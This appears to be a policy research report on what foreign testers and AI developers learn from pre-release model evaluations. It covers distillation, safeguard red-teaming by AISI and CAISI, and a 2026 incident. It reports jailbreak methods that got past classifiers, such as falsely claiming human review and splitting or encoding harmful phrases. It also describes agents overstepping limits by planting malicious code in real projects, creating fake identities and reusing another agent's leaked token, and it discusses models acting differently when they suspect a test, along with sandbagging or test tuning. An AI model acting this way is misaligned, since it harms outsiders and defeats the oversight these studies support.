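These arguments are persuasive against the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but less so against Anthropic's milder claim. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and both Lambert and the Zyphra essay accept that distilled data is an efficient way to get one. The alternatives need more computing power, which Chinese companies are short of. Lambert himself describes access to American models as a way for a company that can't buy enough chips to get the benefit of more computing power. Distillation may therefore save months in some areas even if no Chinese company depends on it.

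Public evidence isn't yet enough to tell how many months. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they trained on text from Claude's reasoning, but this doesn't show how much of the text a company used or what it gained. A direct test would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the extracted data and one without, but only the Chinese companies could run it. A rougher test may be whether Chinese models start to fall further behind, as they should if Anthropic's new defences work as well as it estimates and distillation is as central as the US agencies claim. If they keep pace, the sceptics were probably right, unless the companies have found other ways to get access.

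### What a formal evaluation would add

Outsiders can collect a lot without permission, and that matters more for a decision about testing than the dispute about China's progress. AISI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders is a useful comparison because the number of runs is public.

| Source of the outputs | Recorded volume | What the outputs were |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's use of Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | Mostly coding and tool use |
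| Moonshot's use of Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Coding, tool use and other skills, with later attempts to get reasoning |
| DeepSeek's use of Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grades and politically safe answers |
| The campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts | Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning |
| AISI's test of Astra | 999 runs | Long hacking exercises, with raw reasoning and the cyber classifiers off |

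A single run may involve many exchanges, because an agent working on a long exercise may call the model many times. If each of AISI's runs took 100 exchanges, the test would have produced about 100,000 exchanges. This is two-thirds of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and less than 1% of the number it attributed to MiniMax. Ten tests of that size would produce a sixteenth as many exchanges as the three campaigns combined.

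For general skills such as coding, a formal evaluation would therefore add little to what a determined rival already gets through public access. It would also be a poor way to hide bulk data collection. A tester works under its own name, often on a dedicated account, so the developer would notice if it asked for 13 million responses. A company using a reseller to hide its identity might blend in with the reseller's other customers.

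The number of outputs matters much less when the outputs differ in kind. Zhang and colleagues' student models learned far more maths and science from full traces than from final answers to the same questions, and more final answers wouldn't necessarily have closed that gap. Lambert thinks a frontier model's outputs are very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries suggests the same for hacking. 新智元 adds that both groups of students started from the same base model and that the training material included traces from a teacher of Astra's level.

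Outputs from a model without safeguards are harder for a rival to get elsewhere. Customers can sometimes trick a model into answering a harmful request, but a tester with a helpful-only version can ask openly and get the best answer the model can produce every time. The targets that Anthropic listed for the three companies did not include hacking or biology. The companies may have wanted commercially useful skills, or Claude's safeguards may have made the dangerous ones too difficult to collect. Either way, a few thousand outputs from dangerous-capability tests would contain material largely missing from the 16 million ordinary exchanges.

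The American agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. The agencies say that Chinese companies already check for such countermeasures, but a company using false accounts can never be sure that it has caught every altered answer. A tester, by contrast, normally has the developer's assurance that the model is the real one, although the tester may be unable to verify this.

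Lambert remarks that good prompts are now often the hardest part of a training set to obtain, which complicates the comparison. A government tester writes its own prompts and builds realistic exercises, so it has that part before the test begins. But a developer allowed to keep those prompts and exercises would get it too.

Early access would give a rival extra time. Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access lasts at least 20 business days, or four weeks, which is longer than the 15 days in Xian's joke about Kimi K3. If the argument over K3 depends on whether Moonshot had enough time to use Fable's outputs, four more weeks could have made a difference. In practice, some testers get much less time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and a head start that short would be of little help to a company that can begin collecting outputs on the day of release.

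All of this assumes that the developer will soon sell the model to the public. In February, Lambert suggested that companies worried enough about distillation could restrict their best models to their own products, though he didn't expect any leading developer to stop selling direct access soon. If one did, a rival would have far fewer ordinary outputs to collect, so the same evaluation would give the rival a much larger advantage.

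## What published evaluations show that foreign testers learned

AISI and CAISI have published some of what they learned from formal evaluations, enough to compare tests that a developer agreed to with tests of models anyone can download. Their reports contain a lot about what models can do and how to get past their safeguards, but almost nothing about how developers train them.

| What a tester could learn | Reports on closed American models | Reports on downloadable Chinese models |
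|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Scores in hacking, biology and software work, some of them on private tests | Scores on public and private tests, and an estimated lag in months |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Many working attacks, which often led the developers to make repairs | How often common attacks succeed |
| How safeguards are built | Architecture, prototypes, filter scores and the reasoning of monitoring models | Almost nothing |
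| Training methods | Almost nothing | Nothing |

### Two tests before release in 2024

In late 2024, the UK's AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) jointly tested two American models before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a limited period of access. The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and published a summary on 18 December.

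The British team tested o1 on 47 hacking challenges, including 32 that the team had developed privately. At the "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best of four earlier models. The American team used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model 35%. On the British team's private software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded half the time and the best earlier model two-thirds of the time.

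Once o1 was on sale, anyone could repeat the American hacking tests. The British results were harder to reproduce, but they mostly showed that o1 wasn't a big step up in dangerous abilities. Some of the low scores may have come from faults in the version the institutes received, which had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The institutes had to adapt their own programs to help it recover from errors. They learned about faults in an unfinished product that customers might never see, but this would hardly help a rival build such a model.

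AISI didn't publish its biology findings on o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the published biology results from the earlier test of Sonnet also came only from the American side. The British government therefore learned things about two foreign models that it did not make public. AISI may have found something alarming, or it may have thought that any description of its biology tests would help the wrong people.

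### The network that AISI expected to last

Two years later, AISI's tests of OpenAI's Astra models produced far more striking results. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in each of its earlier simulated networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

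*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test. The model started on a Linux machine that could reach the company's network, but it had no login details for that network. AISI told it to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account for the company's research computers, and gave it no further help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
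|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had a pre-release version of the model, with its cyber safeguards off, from 10 to 13 November 2026. The main conclusion soon became public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card, published on 17 November, already gave the model the company's top cybersecurity rating, "Critical". Zero Energy tests almost exactly one of the ways a model can earn that rating under OpenAI's definition, which is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

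Four days after AISI's test ended, it was public that OpenAI thought its model was capable of such an attack. Until AISI published its report on 1 December, AISI's remaining advantage was that it had confirmed this independently and had a good idea of the cost. The cost matters to a government planning its defences, because many more criminals can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that needs a team of specialists.

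The result for the older GPT-6 Astra probably added more. Customers had been using that model since September, and the public evidence on this point was fairly reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". A government that relied on this assessment would have underestimated the model. AISI was surprised too, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports.

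Zero Energy was easier to attack than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and skip the first stage of the break-in. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and there was no security team to notice an attack. AISI still has reason to call the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or human help might improve the models' results. But AISI can't yet tell how the models would do against a well-defended company with staff on watch.

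AISI also obtained records of 23 successful break-ins. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks. Some of their techniques may work on real Windows networks. A rival state with the same transcripts could use those techniques, and some governments would value them more than the model's score.

### Inside the safeguards

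The clearest evidence of additional learning comes from UK AISI's work on safeguards. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says it wants to help developers strengthen their systems and help governments understand the risks better. Learning about foreign companies' models is therefore part of the work's purpose.

Much of the work consists of looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

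Anthropic also gave the testers live scores from the filters. A tester who sees the score for a blocked request knows how close it came to getting through and can change the wording and try again, whereas a customer learns only that the request failed. Anthropic also supplied its internal reports on the safeguards and a detailed content policy, which included specific requests that the filters should block.

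With this help, the institutes found many weaknesses. In one case, falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material bypassed the filters entirely. Other attacks encoded harmful requests or split harmful phrases into pieces that looked innocent. One universal jailbreak was so effective that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and the two teams met about once a week until August. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. From that reasoning, AISI could see why a monitor had caught an attack or let it through. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts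 so that AISI could keep trying after a failed attack.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder to discover for malicious users without AISI's access and expertise. Developers rarely confirm publicly that a foreign tester learned more than customers could. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of AISI's access from that of its skill, but skill alone wouldn't have let AISI see the monitors' reasoning.

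CAISI's main discovery at OpenAI came from domestic testing, since both organizations are American. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with a trick that takes control of the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. CAISI found them in the released product, so a skilled customer could have found them too, although OpenAI says early access had helped CAISI understand how the system was built.

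Knowing about a weakness mostly stops being useful once the developer fixes it. An ally reports what it finds, so its advantage may last days or weeks. A hostile tester could report a few minor flaws to look cooperative and keep the most useful one secret. It could then use that flaw to get help with hacking or biology from the released model, or to collect training material that the safeguards would otherwise block. The published record shows how many weaknesses a well-equipped tester can find, but understates how long a rival could benefit from them.

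Knowledge of how safeguards work stays useful longer than knowledge of a single jailbreak. A developer can fix one jailbreak overnight, but Anthropic had to restructure its system to remove a class of them. Testers can also turn experience into general methods. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It also lists tests of the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which customers never encounter.

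Developers publish some of this information themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Foreign governments can learn these rates, and that the safeguards are imperfect, without running a test. By the time UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, though one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Details of which attack works now, and why, remain private.

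### Models that anyone can download

CAISI's reports on Chinese models mostly cover downloadable ones, which a tester can run without the developer's permission or knowledge. The tester can also repeat a test on exactly the same model months later, which isn't possible with a closed model once the tester's account has expired.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for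 the American models.

CAISI published these results with an endorsement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. That is a fair objection to claims that DeepSeek's models are spying tools, but it doesn't refute CAISI's figures, which measure how easily outsiders can misuse the models. Closed models usually run behind filters on the developer's servers, while downloaded weights come without them. If CAISI ran the weights itself, as it did in later tests, the filters may explain part of the difference in jailbreak results.

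DeepSeek V4 Pro is a more informative case because the developer and the tester reached different conclusions about it. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind.

To get this estimate, CAISI treated models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

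p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to five subjects. It converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then drew a trend line through each country's best models over time and measured the gap between the lines.

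The result depends heavily on which tests are included. V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6, among other models, on DeepSeek's own figures.

| CAISI's test | Kept from developers? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 46% | 32% (estimate) |
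| PortBench (software) | Yes | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | Mostly | 63% | 46% |

V4 kept up with Opus on the science and maths tests but fell well behind on both tests that developers couldn't prepare for. It also fell behind in hacking, where CAISI took its challenges from a university's cybersecurity platform, so secret questions don't explain the whole gap.

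CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good reply to anyone who suspects it of picking tests on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. Neither step settles which skills should count. AISI looked only at hacking and put V4 four to seven months behind. DeepSeek also can't check PortBench, because CAISI hasn't published it.

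CAISI's evaluation of V4 produced new information because only CAISI could run PortBench, not because of its access to the model. If a tester has only public benchmarks, testing a downloadable model will teach it little that it couldn't read elsewhere.

Some of CAISI's findings did not require private tests. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. Any bilingual customer could have noticed this difference, though without such precise figures.

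### When the weights have not arrived yet

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without waiting for the weights. They wrote that they ran only a selective set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but didn't elaborate. There may have been technical limits, or they may not have wanted to send their private tests to someone else's servers.

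One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, but it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also used The Last Ones, AISI's older and more weakly defended simulated network. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

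These figures were enough for a useful warning that K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But the institutes had to base their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models. UK AISI said that month that it planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published them. Waiting for the weights probably delayed more detailed results by a few weeks. With a closed model, the institutes would have needed the developer's permission throughout.

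### Why training methods are missing

OpenAI's account says that some of AISI's findings led the company to retrain parts of its filters, which is the closest the record comes to discussing training methods. AISI presumably learned roughly what OpenAI had changed, since it tested the next version. Neither company describes giving AISI any information about how it trained the underlying models. The news outlet The Decoder speculated about Kimi K3's training in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, suggesting distillation as a possible reason for the model's weak results. The institutes' assessment doesn't mention distillation.

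For closed models, the lack of information about training methods in AISI's published reports is weak evidence that it learned nothing about them, because developers would almost certainly ask a tester to leave this out. AISI has also described only some of its evaluations in detail, so it may have learned more than it published. Some of what it did publish, such as its support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, repeated a conclusion that was already public, so the reports also don't show how much its testing added to what was already known.

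The reports on Chinese models are better evidence. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no say in what CAISI published, and CAISI had the complete weights of several models. The US government also had a strong incentive to publicise any finding that the two companies had copied American models. Yet the evaluations contain nothing about training. CAISI may have kept such findings secret or never looked for them. A simpler explanation is that testing what a model can do reveals little about how its developer made it, which would fit the experiments on recovering a model's design from its outputs.

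A tester can also learn how a model was trained from the developer's staff. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions with the people who knew a model best, including on how to get the most out of it and the results of internal tests. Anthropic later described daily contact with the two institutes during critical phases, and frequent "technical deep-dives". An engineer explaining why a model fails at some task could easily mention how the company trained it. AISI limits who can see sensitive material and gives each main company a code name, which should reduce the risk that one developer's secrets reach another. These measures don't stop the AISI staff in the meeting from learning the secrets, and no published report would record that they had.

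## What a developer can learn about a tester from its tests

A developer that studies a foreign tester's questions can learn which threats worry the tester's government, how much the government knows about them, and how skilled its testers are. There is hardly any public evidence of a developer doing this. The best-documented case is a British test that went wrong in July 2026. Most of what AISI and the American companies published about it concerns the models' behaviour, so readers have to infer what it revealed about the tester.

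### What reaches the developer's servers

In a hacking test, the tester gives the model a task and a computer to work on. The model writes a command, and the tester's software runs it and sends the output back so the model can choose its next step. The simulated network can run entirely on the tester's machines, but everything the model reads about it passes through the developer's servers.

| What the developer can see | What it may reveal about the tester | Why it can mislead |
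|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which threats it tests and what it already knows about them | The tester may have copied the questions from a public benchmark |
| Tools and their output | Which real systems it is imitating, and its technical skill | Testers simplify their simulations |
| Timing | How quickly it reacts to a new model, and when it stops work | The developer may have set the dates |
| Repeated attempts | Which results it wants to measure precisely | It may be repeating a run after a technical fault |
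| Scoring material | What it counts as a dangerous success | It may do the scoring on its own machines |

Scoring material can also reach a company whose model isn't being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to run simulated hacking scenarios on eight models, three of them from OpenAI. If AISI accessed Opus 5 through Anthropic's servers, Anthropic received material from tests of a competitor's models.

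The volume of a tester's traffic wouldn't stop a host from searching it. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic was looking for accidents, but a host could use the same method to search a tester's traffic for clues about the tester's interests.

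### Estimating priorities from task counts

The simplest way to estimate a tester's priorities is to count its tasks. Suppose a host sees 400 tasks, of which 120 concern attacks on computer networks and 70 concern each of four other dangers. Network attack's share is 30%. If the tasks were a random sample of the tester's concerns, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.045

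or about 4.5 percentage points, so network attack would clearly rank first. The host could also learn where the tester isn't looking. If some other danger never appeared in the 400 tasks, the same assumption would put its share of the tester's concerns below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

The tester could add decoys, meaning tasks whose results it doesn't need. If it spread 400 decoys evenly over the five domains, each would gain 80, and network attack would account for 200 of 800 tasks, or 25%. A host that knew this rule could undo it. If *q* is the observed share, *n* the number of real tasks, *m* the number of decoys and *k* the number of domains, the real share is

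*p* = [(*n* + *m*)*q* − *m*/*k*] / *n*

which here gives (200 − 80) / 400, or 30% again.

Hiding the number of decoys from the host would protect the tester better. If 600 of the 800 tasks were decoys, each domain would contain 120 of them, leaving 80 network tasks among the 200 real ones, or 40%. Choosing each decoy's domain at random would help less. With 400 decoys, it would widen the host's margin of error from 4.5 points to about 6.

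Spreading decoys evenly across categories also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the host would still see that network attack ranked first. To hide that, the tester would have to put its decoys in the categories where it had fewer real tasks.

| Domain | Real tasks | With 400 even decoys | With 200 targeted decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 120 (30%) | 200 (25%) | 120 (20%) |
| Each of the other four | 70 (17.5%) | 150 (18.75%) | 120 (20%) |

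Targeted decoys hide the ranking at half the cost, but only if the host can't tell them from real tasks. The host might recognise the decoys because the tester never repeats them or follows them up with harder versions.

Even without decoys, task counts are a poor measure of priorities, because they also reflect how easy tasks are to write and mark. Software can check whether a model has found a hidden file, while a biology answer may need an expert to read it. Suppose a biology task takes five days to prepare and every other task takes one. The 70 biology tasks would then take 350 of the 680 working days, just over half, and the 120 network tasks would take 18%. The effort behind AISI's own work varies at least this much. Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write 100 scenarios, while AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which a host might count as a single task.

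A government may also divide the work between agencies, so a subject missing from one agency's tests may be another agency's main concern. A careful host would consider the money and expert time behind each task, and give more weight to the content of the questions than to their number.

### What DeepSeek's questions gave away

Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's use of Claude is the best public example of a developer inferring a foreign organisation's aims from its queries. DeepSeek wasn't testing Claude for safety and allegedly used false accounts, so it had more reason than an official tester to disguise what it was doing.

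The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information sent with a query. An official tester already identifies itself, but the developer might still learn from metadata which of the tester's teams was working on which threat.

The prompts gave evidence of DeepSeek's aims. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training material for a reasoning model. In others, it asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

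The last conclusion is plausible, but questions show what someone is interested in more clearly than why they are interested. A researcher studying censorship could send similar prompts. Anthropic also had other clues, including DeepSeek's business and China's censorship rules.

An official tester's prompts may be easier to interpret than DeepSeek's, because a test has to tell the model what to achieve, so the prompt usually states the goal. But the stated goal can differ from what the evaluation is meant to measure. A host that saw AISI's test of whether Astra would attack outsiders might have thought it tested hacking skill, when AISI wanted to know whether the model would respect limits.

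### The British test that went wrong

On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine evaluation to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in nine of its runs, and Sol did so in one.

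In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), that a machine in the test contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 created fake identities to press them to accept the code, but they refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

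Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have been watching the test. AISI's own security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. OpenAI (2026) says AISI told it on 3 August, the day before AISI published its report. If OpenAI had been reading the traffic as it arrived, it would probably have found out earlier. This is weak evidence that a developer may leave a trusted tester's prompts unread.

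Anthropic later studied the transcripts under an agreement with AISI. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a few researchers at both organisations could read the full versions, while a larger group could see copies with sensitive information removed. These terms suggest that Anthropic wasn't free to read whatever copy it held. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for independent review.

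Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside AISI's study. It covers the most serious of the 43 runs in detail and the other eight in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds more briefly. Anthropic was examining its own model and clearly learned about that model's failures, including a kind of social engineering it said it had never seen the model aim at real people before. Anyone reading the same transcripts to gather intelligence would also have learned a good deal about AISI.

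Developers could see how AISI sets a task. OpenAI says the model was told to act as a cybersecurity expert, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of hidden data. The prompt listed the networks the model was allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. A reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes another instruction, which told the model not to give up if its first approach failed.

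The transcripts also contained details of the test network. AISI removed the network's codename and some technical details from its study, so it evidently considers them sensitive. But one published excerpt from Mythos 5's answers mentions a machine that contacted GitHub every minute or two. OpenAI adds that Sol prepared an attack on a known flaw in software running in the network. A host could use clues like these to work out which kinds of system a tester was imitating. This would matter most if the tester had modelled its simulation on a real government network.

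AISI had left the internet open without telling the models how they were allowed to use it, because it hadn't anticipated that they would act against real people. A developer that read the prompt on the first day could have noticed this gap before AISI did. A hostile host could keep quiet about such a gap and learn which dangerous behaviour its tester was likely to miss.

The transcripts also exposed ordinary mistakes, such as AISI giving some runs the wrong instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. AISI also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. A rival might value knowing about this weakness in the tester's own security more than a list of test subjects.

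Information leaked from one company's test into another's. An agent in the evaluation left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with other agents and explained how to reuse its accounts. Sol found and used an access token that another company's agent had left on GitHub. Sol's log would therefore contain traces of AISI's work with a competitor's model, although AISI had run the two models separately.

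All this reveals little about Britain's threat priorities. AISI has openly tested hacking ability since 2023, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so Anthropic already knew that the subject mattered. AISI also published most of the design details described here. Beyond what was public, Anthropic gained mainly the redacted details and the full transcripts.

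A developer can turn the full transcripts back into a test. Anthropic replayed the most serious run many times without internet access, using a Claude model to imitate the responses of the network and websites. When the replays started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to say that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. Anthropic also ran the scenario on newer models, including one it used only for internal research. It didn't need AISI's simulated network for any of this, although it acknowledged that the replays might not match the original conditions.

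The incident may also lead developers to ask for more information before a test. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also mentions practices the company has developed for outside evaluators. These precautions are sensible after a test that reached real people, but they would require a tester to explain its riskiest experiments in advance. The developer could then learn about the tester's plans without reading any of its prompts.

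The timing of AISI's traffic would have given the host another clue. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its work around the end of September. Even without an announcement, developers could have noticed that the traffic had stopped.

### When the question is secret

Hacking tests can use invented companies and ordinary software, but nuclear and biological tests are harder to disguise because the question itself may contain a secret. If a government asks a model whether a particular cheap method could help build a weapon, a developer who sees the question learns that someone in government thinks it might, even if the model doesn't answer.

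The order of a tester's questions can also reveal the correct answers, even if the tester keeps them on its own machines. If the tester moves on after one reply and asks for more detail after another, the developer can guess which reply was right. A fixed list of questions would avoid this, but the tester couldn't follow up on anything unexpected.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has worked around this problem with Anthropic. It began testing Claude's nuclear knowledge in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had also developed a filter to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could share, which Anthropic used to write artificial examples for the filter. Anthropic could therefore build the filter without receiving the agency's secret questions,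 though it presumably learned something from the list about what the agency considers dangerous.

Little is public about what else Anthropic learned from this work, and nothing about whether the agency's questions changed what its staff knew about nuclear weapons. The arrangement is a poor guide to cross-border testing. An American agency can give American staff security clearances, or run a model in a classified facility if the company agrees. A foreign tester would have to send its secrets to servers in another country or persuade the host to let the model leave its servers. If the two countries were rivals, the tester would probably refuse the first option and the host the second.

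There is even less evidence for biology, where no published account describes what a developer learned from a government's questions. AISI left its biology findings on o1 out of its 2024 report, but its questions had presumably passed through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have known more about the questions than the public did.

The closest case involving a rival is Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI did limited testing of the model before its weights were public, and they may have held back private tests to keep them off Moonshot's servers.

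### Tuning a model to known tests

A developer that has seen a test can train its next model to do well on it. The score then reflects that preparation, and the tester may overestimate the model's ability. For dangerous skills, a developer may instead want a low score, which makes its model look safe. It could train the model to fail or refuse tasks that resemble the test while leaving the underlying skill intact.

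Tuning can also happen by accident. Test questions may end up in training data, or a company may keep adjusting a model until it passes a check that no longer measures what it was supposed to. The second is often called "Goodharting", after an economist's warning about using measures as targets. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses both risks in its account of how the company trained Claude Mythos Preview.

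The tests that followed the July incident show how hard it would be to recognise tuning. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. If a rival had produced these results after seeing the test, many observers would suspect that it had trained its models to pass.

AISI found another possible explanation. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test, and they had no information about how Anthropic had trained the models. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained any model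 on AISI's private tests, or that any other developer has trained one on a government's tests.

Some forms of tuning leave traces in the transcripts. UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. A reviewer might notice a model producing hidden data before the model had found it, but would find it much harder to notice that a model had practised the same route through a similar network.

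A tester can look for tuning by comparing old tasks with new ones that no developer has seen. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 old tasks and 60 of 100 new ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 20. But the new tasks may simply be harder. To check this, the tester could give both sets to a model whose developer had never seen either, and see whether the gap disappeared.

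Each new task works for this purpose only until the tester runs it on a developer's servers. A tester can keep writing new short questions. But if a simulated network takes five months to build, the tester may have to choose between using it to test a foreign model now and keeping it secret for a more dangerous model later.

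## How governments have treated early access, and what it would give a rival

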